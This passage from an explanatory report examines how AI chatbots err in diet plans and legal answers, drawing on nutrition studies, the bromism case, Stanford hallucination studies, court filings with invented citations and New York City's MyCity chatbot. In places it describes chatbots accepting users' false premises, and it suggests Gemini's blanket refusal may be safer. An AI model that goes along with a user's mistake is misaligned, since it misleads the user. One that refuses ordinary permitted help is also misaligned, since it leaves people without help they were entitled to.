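Multiplying by 1.55 for a sedentary life gives 2,669 kcal a day. For obese adolescents, the method then subtracts about 500 kcal, which should lead to a loss of half a kilogram a week, and adds a small allowance for growth. The result for her is roughly 2,170 kcal a day.

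Her target is close to the average for the dietitian's four plans, which was about 2,230 kcal based on the study's statistics. The researchers fitted a line relating the energy gap between the two kinds of plan to their midpoint: gap = 573 + 0.065 × midpoint. A gap of 695 kcal corresponds to a midpoint of about 1,880 kcal, so the dietitian's plans averaged about 2,230 kcal and the chatbots' about 1,530. The approximate weights in this table are calculated from those totals and the differences and percentages in the paper.

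| | Dietitian | Chatbots | Recommended share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2,230 kcal | 1,530 kcal | – |
| Carbohydrate | 250 g (44–46%) | 135 g (32.4–36.3%) | 45–65% |
| Fat | 90 g (36–37%) | 75 g (41.5–44.5%) | 25–35% |
| Protein | 105 g (18–20%) | 85 g (21.5–23.7%) | 10–30% |

The chatbots' menus contained less carbohydrate, fat and protein than the dietitian's. Carbohydrate accounted for about two thirds of the energy shortfall (115 g at 4 kcal per gram is 460 kcal), so fat and protein supplied a larger share of the menus' energy. The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes the protein difference as an increase of 19.9 g. The tables subtract the chatbots' figures from the dietitian's, so a teenager following the chatbots' menus would eat about 20 g less protein a day.

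The protein share was also within the range used for the dietitian's plans, though above a stricter 20% limit that the paper cites elsewhere. The shares of carbohydrate and fat are harder to defend. The chatbots' menus went well over the recommended limit for fat, which the dietitian's plans exceeded only slightly.

Bilen and colleagues suspect that the models reproduce the low-carbohydrate diets that dominate weight-loss advice online. They did not test this, but they cite a similar result from Özlü Karahan and Kenger, who found that carbohydrate supplied about 23% of the energy in ChatGPT-4o's weight-management menus, compared with 52% in dietitians' menus.

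By the study's estimate, about 95% of individual menus should fall between 1,473 kcal below the dietitian's plan and 82 kcal above it. Levels of most B vitamins were close to the dietitian's, while iron and zinc varied from chatbot to chatbot. Some menus contained more vitamin D, folate or calcium than the dietitian's plan, so the evidence that the menus lacked vitamins in general is much weaker than the evidence that they had too few calories.

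### What a shortfall could do during growth

Seven hundred kilocalories is about one meal. Adolescents, unlike adults, are still growing. In Contemporary Pediatrics' *Ayşe Betül Bilen, PhD, notes metabolic and developmental risks of AI-generated diets* (2026), Bilen explains that people form much of their lifetime bone mass in adolescence, and that a sustained shortfall could harm bones, interfere with puberty and make it harder to concentrate.

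By the dietitian's rule, cutting 500 kcal a day leads to a loss of half a kilogram a week, so cutting a further 695 kcal a day would bring the loss to about 1.2 kg a week. The guidelines behind the dietitian's plans set a maximum of 1 kg a week for obese adolescents. For the two overweight adolescents, they recommend holding weight steady or slowing its gain, without an energy cut.

Strict dieting also increases the risk of eating disorders. Bilen and colleagues cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19, in which 31.4% looked online for information on healthy eating, including from ChatGPT, and only 10.5% had asked a family doctor. In the same survey, 10.5% reported controlling their weight in unhealthy ways, such as vomiting after meals or taking laxatives. In Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, Stephanie Partridge, a nutrition researcher at the University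 of Sydney, says teenagers should not restrict calories without supervision from health professionals. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian who treats eating disorders, describes patients who believe her advice but side with the chatbot because they think her advice does not apply to them.

Nobody followed the diets, however, so the study did not measure how they affected growth or eating habits. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, whereas real teenagers might leave out their weight, ask for something more extreme, or mention a sport that raises their energy needs. Rebecca Raeside, also at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that the young people she works with often combine chatbot answers with other information, so they may not follow a plan exactly.

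The comparison also depends on one dietitian's standard. Another dietitian might have planned somewhat smaller meals, especially for the two overweight adolescents, because the prompts asked for weight loss and the reference plans for those two did not aim for it. But that difference can't explain most of the gap. If the chatbots had cut the usual 500 kcal for the overweight adolescents and matched the dietitian for the obese ones, the average gap would have been 250 kcal, not 695.

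### Adults who give a calorie target

Users who know how much energy they need can put the figure in the prompt, but evidence that this works is mixed. Bilen and colleagues report that Papastratis and colleagues found that stating the energy target made plans much more accurate, while Niszczota and Rybicka found that ChatGPT still got the energy content of some meals wrong.

*Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans* (Kaya Kaçar, Kaçar and Avery, 2025) tested daily plans that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT 4.0 wrote for a 35-year-old man or woman, with targets from 1,400 to 1,800 kcal. Of the 30 plans, ten from each chatbot, 14 came within 10% of the target. None of ChatGPT's plans missed by 20% or more, but half of Gemini's exceeded the target by at least that much. On a 1,400 kcal diet, 20% is 280 kcal, enough to cancel more than half of a 500 kcal daily cut. With only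 ten plans, Gemini's true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, but the result shows that chatbots sometimes provide too much food rather than too little.

The researchers also scored each plan on the Diet Quality Index-International, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Part of the score | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of food groups | 14.90 | 15 |
| Variety of protein sources | 4.87 | 5 |
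| Enough fibre, vitamins and other essentials | 34.07 | 40 |
| Limits on fat, salt and empty calories | 17.70 | 30 |
| Balance of nutrients and types of fat | 0.27 | 10 |
| Total | 71.80 | 100 |

Kaya Kaçar and colleagues consider a total score above 70 satisfactory. But balance counts for only a tenth of the score, so a plan can pass 70 with almost no points for balance. ChatGPT's ten plans scored zero for it. The adolescent menus had much the same fault, offering a range of ordinary foods in the wrong proportions. A user would struggle to notice this from the list of meals.

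Another study, *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0*, used the same index and found similar totals of 76.2 for ChatGPT-4.0 and 73.4 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference could be due to chance. Ingredients for ChatGPT's plans cost about 85 yuan, compared with about 105 yuan for DeepSeek's.

Bilen and colleagues cite a systematic review in which most studies judged ChatGPT's dietary advice satisfactory, and a few rated it equal to or better than a dietitian's. *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots* (Ponzo, Rosato and colleagues, 2024) reports another test, in which most of the doctors, dietitians and nurse practitioners who read weight-loss plans by ChatGPT 4.0 could not tell them from human ones. This suggests the plans read well and made general sense, but it is weaker evidence of their nutritional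 quality, because even an expert may miss an error of several hundred kilocalories without adding up the portions.

### Patients with several conditions

A diet for someone who is ill has to meet several requirements, which can conflict. In June 2024, Ponzo and colleagues described two invented patients to ten chatbots on three consecutive days. One was a 35-year-old man with obesity and no other illness. The other was a 65-year-old woman with obesity, type 2 diabetes, reduced muscle mass and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The prompt did not mention kidney disease, so the chatbots had to infer it.

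Three dietitians scored the answers against clinical guidelines. For the man, accuracy ranged from 21.1% for Copilot to 67.2% for ChatGPT 3.5. For the woman, the highest score was 46.2%, from ChatGPT 4.0. Topics that an answer didn't cover scored zero, so these percentages understate how much of the advice was correct. Gemini responded that it was not a dietitian and wrote no plan for either patient. That lowered its score, but declining may be safer than giving a bad plan to someone with kidney disease.

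The most serious contradictions were about protein. Weak kidneys are a reason to limit it and muscle loss is a reason to eat more, so the woman needed one amount that took both into account. ChatGPT 4.0, Pi AI and Chatsonic each recommended both more protein and less in the same answer. A reader might notice that contradiction, but errors in the totals were harder to see. On one day, ChatGPT 4.0's calorie total for its plan differed from the dietitians' calculation by 45.5%, and for another chatbot, ZenoChat, the difference was 55%.

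All ten chatbots have changed since 2024, so their ranking is out of date. Newer models may have less difficulty combining several conditions, but the later diet-plan studies did not repeat the woman's case.

### Menus after weight-loss surgery

*Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery* (Bolat Yilmaz, Kenger and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots' diet plans for patients recovering from a sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes most of the stomach. These patients move from liquids to purées and then to solid food over several weeks, and they need supplements because they can eat very little. An omission from their diet plan could harm them quickly. The researchers invented 40 patients and asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok-3 to each write a menu for every patient on days 5, 16 and 35 after surgery. A dietitian checked the resulting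 360 menus against US guidelines.

These are the shares of day 5 menus that included three of the recommendations:

| Recommendation | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a multivitamin | 27.5% | 97.5% | 90% |
| Take iron | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Eat enough protein | 87.5% | 15% | 5% |

None of the ChatGPT or Grok menus for day 5 recommended thiamine (vitamin B1), although the guidelines call for at least 12 mg a day. A severe lack of thiamine can damage the nerves and the brain. The paper's figures show that multivitamins were mainly a problem for ChatGPT, although the paper's summary reports substantial gaps in all three models. ChatGPT recommended them in 22.5% of its menus for day 35, while DeepSeek and Grok did so in nearly all of theirs. The thiamine gap may be a little smaller than it looks, because a menu earned the point only if it mentioned thiamine, and many multivitamins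 contain some, though usually far less than 12 mg.

Some menus also included food with the wrong texture. On day 5, patients should have only liquids, but 42.5% of DeepSeek's menus and 17.5% of Grok's included something else. Food that is too solid could cause problems at the next meal, sooner than a missing supplement, which can take weeks to matter.

Diet plans with good written advice sometimes had inadequate menus. All of Grok's plans for day 35 included advice on protein intake, but patients who followed the menus would typically have eaten less than the recommended minimum of 60 g a day.

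Repeating a prompt could produce a very different plan. Bolat Yilmaz and colleagues repeated the prompts for three of the patients twice, first nine months after the original test and then later that same day. For one patient, Grok's three liquid menus supplied 214, 822 and 1,321 kcal. A model update could explain the difference between the first two menus, but not the difference of about 500 kcal between the last two, which Grok produced on the same day.

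The prompts were short and did not ask about supplements, so a patient who asked follow-up questions might have learned about them. Most patients also leave hospital with written instructions and a follow-up appointment, and the chatbots' plans regularly recommended seeing a dietitian. The menus are riskiest for someone who has lost touch with the clinic and uses a chatbot instead. Graders in an earlier study found fewer errors in chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery than in surgeons' answers, but that study used single questions. A chatbot that leaves vitamins out of a menu may still answer correctly when someone asks whether they need them after surgery.

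### The man who ate bromide

Studies that use simulated patients cannot show actual harm, so that evidence has to come from individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, August 2025) describes the best-known case, that of a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, a chemical once common in sedatives.

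The man had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, is bad for health. He could find advice only on cutting down on sodium. Inspired by having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment with removing chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors who treated him think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

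He then went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. A blood test showed unusually high chloride even though he had given it up, but high levels of bromide can cause a falsely high reading on the standard chloride test. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3 mg/L. He recovered over three weeks in hospital with fluids and a temporary course of antipsychotic medication.

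ChatGPT's part in this is uncertain because the doctors never had access to the man's conversation. The dates suggest he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Asking the same question again can't recover the original answer, since answers vary and depend on what the user typed earlier in the chat. He may have said he wanted to eat the substitute, or asked a general chemistry question.

When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide is a reasonable answer for some chemical uses, so the test shows how the answer to a general question could mislead someone planning a diet, but not that ChatGPT would have recommended bromide as food. Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT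 and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The company pointed to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users should not rely on them as a sole source.

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026) tested four chatbots on the man's question and five common health questions. None of them repeated the bromide mistake. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and informal, and Illingworth had to guess at the original wording. News outlets had also been covering the case for more than a year, so newer models may have learned about it in training or found it through web search. A chatbot could pass this test and still miss the danger of a less well-known substitute. Illingworth judged the answers good overall and was more concerned about what they left out.

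## Invented and misread court cases in legal answers

US courts decide cases partly by following earlier rulings, so a legal answer often cites a court case as its authority. A chatbot may cite a case that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support its claim. Anyone who can look up the ruling can check for both errors, which makes a legal citation easier to grade than a diet plan. Much of the evidence comes from two studies by overlapping teams at Stanford and Yale, which tested models from 2023 and 2024.

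### What early models knew about US court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, randomly selected 15,000 published rulings, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on 14 kinds of question about these rulings, with more than 200,000 queries per model. The easiest questions covered basic facts, such as which judge wrote the opinion. Harder ones required the model to supply a quotation or say whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The hardest required it to say whether two rulings agreed or to state a case's holding (the legal rule it established).

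For nine kinds of question, the researchers compared the answers with existing records and counted any that didn't match as hallucinations, but didn't count refusals. They had no records for the other five kinds, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is false, but this method misses false answers that agree with each other, so it gives only a minimum rate.

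On the nine kinds of question that could be checked against records, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The paper's first version reported a range of 69% to 88%, which people still quote.

The models made more errors on harder tasks. They did best when asked whether a case was real, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case, including invented ones. Asking one of these models to confirm its own citation was therefore a poor way to check it. When asked whether two Supreme Court rulings agreed, the models were wrong about half the time. Of the 5,000 pairs, 2,839 did agree, so a program that always answered "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time.

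The models were more reliable on newer and better-known cases, and on prominent courts than on lower ones. This fits Kalai's explanation of the invented birthdays, since a landmark ruling appears many times in the training text and an obscure one perhaps once. The weakness on obscure cases is a problem for ordinary disputes, which seldom depend on a famous Supreme Court case. The study covered only federal rulings, so it didn't test the models on state courts, which hear most disputes over rent or wages.

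Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with a false premise, such as what year a court overruled a case that had never been overruled. The models often gave a plausible false answer instead of correcting the mistake. A lawyer might notice the error, but someone who has misunderstood the law may take the answer as confirmation.

The 58% figure is not an error rate for legal advice, because few people ask who wrote a randomly chosen opinion and the models had to answer from memory, without looking up sources.

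### Professional tools with a legal database

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research, were selling AI tools that search their databases before answering. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes LexisNexis as promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not keep only the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation material. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or points on which courts differ, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian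 can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded each answer for correctness and for grounding, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim. Suppose a tool correctly says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. It is ungrounded if it cites nothing.

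An accurate answer is correct and grounded. An incomplete answer is a refusal or is ungrounded. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claims, so the term covers much more than invented cases. The last column in the table below is calculated from the others, and some of the paper's figures differ by a percentage point between passages.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
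|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Practical Law. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a full answer, it was wrong about as often as it was right. It often couldn't give one because it searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. The tool seems as safe as Lexis+ AI only when these incomplete answers are counted.

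GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than all three legal research tools. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word but written at Westlaw's length, the share of its complete answers with at least one error would have been roughly

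1 − 0.79^(350 ÷ 219) = 31%

Westlaw's share was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the difference between them.

### A real case cited for the opposite of its ruling

One Westlaw answer concerned people who obtain a loan by fraud. A court can order them to repay the lender's loss, minus any part of the property that the lender got back. According to the answer, the Supreme Court established in *Robers v. United States* that a lender that receives the collateral, such as a house, has got back part of the loan money.

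The case is real and deals with exactly this question, but the Supreme Court ruled the opposite way in 2014. The bank lost money, so only money counts as a return of what it lost.

Suppose someone fraudulently borrows $200,000 to buy a house. The bank takes the house when it is worth $150,000 and later sells it for $120,000. By Westlaw's account, the borrower owes $50,000, because the bank got back $150,000 when it took the house. Under the actual ruling, the borrower owes $80,000, because the bank got back only the $120,000 from the sale. A borrower who relied on Westlaw's answer would expect to pay $30,000 less than the court would order.

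Retrieval can supply a real and relevant case, but the model can still misread it. Judges usually describe the losing side's argument before they reject it, so an opinion contains statements of law that the court did not accept. Magesh and colleagues could not see which passages the model had received, so they can't say exactly where this answer went wrong. They found a clearer example in an answer about the online game *Second Life*. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner.

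A reader who clicked the link to *Robers* would find a real Supreme Court decision on the right subject. They would have to read and understand the decision to discover the error. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such mistakes potentially more dangerous than invented cases, which a simple search can expose.

The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to look for likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause.

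| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread or misreasoned from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was its search for sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about the similar-sounding but unrelated term "moral turpitude". It also presented an old California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned the rule as support. Searching for similar wording can easily lead to this mistake, because a court has to discuss a rule at length to overturn it.

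Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to cases marked as bad law but leaves the sentences based on them. If so, a feature meant to protect users makes these errors harder to catch, because it leaves no citation to check.

Sycophancy rarely caused the errors. Unlike the models in the first study, all the systems were good at correcting false premises, except Practical Law, which mostly refused to answer. But only 22 questions contained a false premise, and for these the researchers also counted a refusal as correct if the system mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

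### The companies' objections

The team's first results, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions it was not built for, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for them. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author, replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

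Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran the same questions on it. The company was right that the choice of product mattered, since the Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law, but the tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The Stanford team rated 42% of Westlaw's answers accurate, but another quarter were incomplete rather than false, so about 67% contained no hallucination. Easier questions in the company's tests could explain much of the remaining gap, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the questions and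 grades.

LexisNexis objected to the broad definition of hallucination. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawNext that the company had promised only that linked citations lead to real documents. That may be true of its product, but a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to the same famous case, even if the case was irrelevant. The company also pointed out that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the test, and that its own analysis had found fewer hallucinations.

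Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were harder than those in a typical day's research, and they do not present 17% or 33% as the rate in everyday use. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and hard questions are fair for that purpose. Questions with false premises did not inflate the error rates, since the tools answered those most accurately. Hallucinations were also common on ordinary bar exam questions.

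### Newer tools and models

The most direct comparison with human lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, which put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Both kinds of AI beat the lawyers on accuracy. In a press release about its own result, Alexi reports that its tool was 80% accurate, against 71% for the lawyers, and was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, meaning statutes and rulings.

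Neither Stanford study measured how often lawyers make mistakes, so the 71% is useful evidence against assuming that a human would have answered correctly. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. vLex, which makes one well-known tool, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. The results therefore can't show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved since 2024.

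General-purpose models still invent cases when people ask them to draft legal documents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) asked successive ChatGPT models to write the kinds of documents in which courts had found false citations, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the rate did not fall consistently across eight generations of models.

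The 6.57% is much lower than the first Stanford study's 58%, but the two figures measure different things. Dahl's team chose the cases, most of them obscure, while here the models could choose familiar ones. ChatGPT 3.5 did so, and half the cases it cited had more than 500 citations in other rulings. The median for GPT-4o was 105. A newer model that cites less famous cases may give a more useful answer, but it also has a higher risk of error.

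Newer models also put more citations in each document. If every citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one fake among ten would be

1 − 0.9343^10 = 49%

Among 20 citations it would be 74%. Invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, so the real share of affected documents is likely lower. But a small error rate per citation can still leave a large share of documents unsafe to file. GPT-5.1 is older than the GPT-5.5 models in some of the health audits above, and a chatbot that searches the web for each case might do better.

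### False citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712, about 90% from 2025. The total had reached 1,600, from 35 countries, by June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* gives the latest figure, 2,203, for what appears to be the same database, with 1,264 (57%) from 2026.

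Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, sorted the US entries from the October download by who had filed the document. People without lawyers filed 885 of the 1,492, or 59%, and lawyers filed 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The share filed by people without lawyers is higher in Canada, where Law360 Canada reports that they submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions, or 78%.

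These counts can't be turned into error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A case enters the database only if a judge discusses the problem, so the database misses fakes that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may be due to judges watching more closely. Not every entry led to a punishment. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, and the median monetary penalty was $3,000.

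People without lawyers account for most of these cases and so bear much of the harm, though this doesn't prove that they make more mistakes per filing than lawyers do. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), points out that most people in the US can't afford a lawyer, so many turn to free or cheap AI tools. A lawyer can at least look up a case in a professional database and recognise a ruling that doesn't fit. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected a man's appeal and warned him about his apparent misuse of AI in researching and drafting his brief.

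*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers may also get worse answers, because they describe their problems in everyday words and may start from a popular misconception about the law. The main risk it describes is that a model will accept the misconception and build its answer on it. This prediction is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. In the second Stanford study, the professional tools corrected most false premises, but legal researchers had written the questions. A layperson's mistake may be harder to spot in a long account of a dispute.

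Most entries don't identify the software. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. The tool was ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57 of these, and a product sold to lawyers in some 30 to 40.

*United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal from Kentucky, is one of the cases that involved a professional product. John Farris's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters AI tool, and generate first drafts of the briefs, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. Howe did not check the drafts properly. Berman (2026), in *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*, writes that the judges of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, became suspicious when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

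They then found three problematic citations. The brief misquoted real rulings and misstated their holdings, much like the Westlaw answer about *Robers*, so checking that the cases existed would not have revealed the errors. According to Vaquill AI, the court warned in its decision of 3 April 2026 that AI tools from reputable legal publishers can still make such errors. The court removed Howe from the case and refused to pay him for his work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Farris, who had not chosen Howe or the software, needed a new lawyer.

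## Everyday legal questions from tenants, workers and small businesses

Tenants, workers and shop owners usually want answers to practical questions, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant over a dog or whether a restaurant can refuse cash. They rarely need a court case to cite, and they may act on the answer without checking the law. The best-documented failures on such questions came from a chatbot that New York City built to help businesses follow city rules.

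### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI services, in autumn 2023. The city promised that the chatbot would give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, an investigation that the nonprofit news outlet The Markup first published in March 2024, found answers that would have led landlords and employers to break the law.

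| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords can turn away tenants who use them | Landlords can't, with a narrow exception |
| Lockouts | A landlord can lock a tenant out | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | There is no limit on what a landlord can charge | Limits apply to the many rent-stabilised homes |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | A 2020 law requires businesses to accept it |
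| Tips | An employer can take workers' tips | Employers can't, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |

The reporters found similar errors in other languages. Their examples show that the chatbot failed on basic rules. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, found the errors on lockouts and rent herself and called those rules fundamental to housing policy. The reporters chose the questions and published no error rate, so the examples don't contradict the city's reply that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers.

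A landlord who relied on the chatbot's answer about vouchers could break the law. Section 8 is a federal programme that pays part of the rent for people on low incomes. The Markup asked, "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" and the chatbot answered no. But Quartz notes that, according to the city's website, it has been illegal since 2008 to refuse tenants over a lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance. The exception covers some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives.

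Suppose the owner of a 20-flat building got this answer and rejected an applicant because she had a voucher. The owner would have broken the law despite asking the city first, and the applicant could file a discrimination complaint. If she had asked the chatbot too, she might have concluded the refusal was legal and dropped the matter, and nobody would have recorded any harm. The Markup acknowledges it is hard to know whether anyone acted on the false answers.

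Asking a second time would probably not have helped. The chatbot once gave a Markup reporter the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. The page included advice to check answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links.

### The city's response

The city kept the chatbot online. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems but argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, although it had introduced the chatbot partly to help businesses avoid violations and fines. The city also corrected some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer.

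The chatbot was still unreliable in 2025. When auditors from the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, asked it about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer (*Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, 2025). Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. These failures are less dangerous than a confident wrong answer about tenants' rights, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

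The city responded that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the city had divided accurate answers by the number of exchanges it had recorded, not by the larger number of questions people had asked, which gave a higher rate. Using the number of questions asked, the auditors put the rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. These figures still rely on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

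User ratings can't show how often the answers were wrong. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all answers, about 2%. People with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

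In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February and was sending visitors to its main website. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that by July, Mamdani faced calls both to expand and to restrict the city's use of AI.

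### Forty consumer questions

The British consumer group Which? tested general-purpose tools on everyday questions. In September 2025, its researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Experts, including staff from Which?'s legal and money helplines, graded the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether an answer carried suitable warnings. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, published that November, gives these overall scores:

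| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

Accuracy was only one of the five criteria, so a score of 71% doesn't mean that 29% of the answers were wrong. The score also covers more than legal advice. Each tool answered each question only once, so the small gaps between the top four aren't a good reason to prefer one over another. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions.

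When researchers asked what rights they had if their broadband was slower than promised, AI Overviews and Meta AI both gave the misleading answer that customers could leave any contract without a penalty. That right comes from a voluntary code and applies only if the provider has signed up to it. A customer who cancelled because of either answer could face an exit fee.

Another question was about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit. Gemini recommended withholding money. Which? advises against this because it can cause deadlock and could put the customer in breach of contract. This is partly a disagreement about tactics, so another expert might have graded the answer less harshly. Gemini also didn't suggest getting legal advice before going to small claims court, though Google told Which? that Gemini recommends consulting professionals on legal matters.

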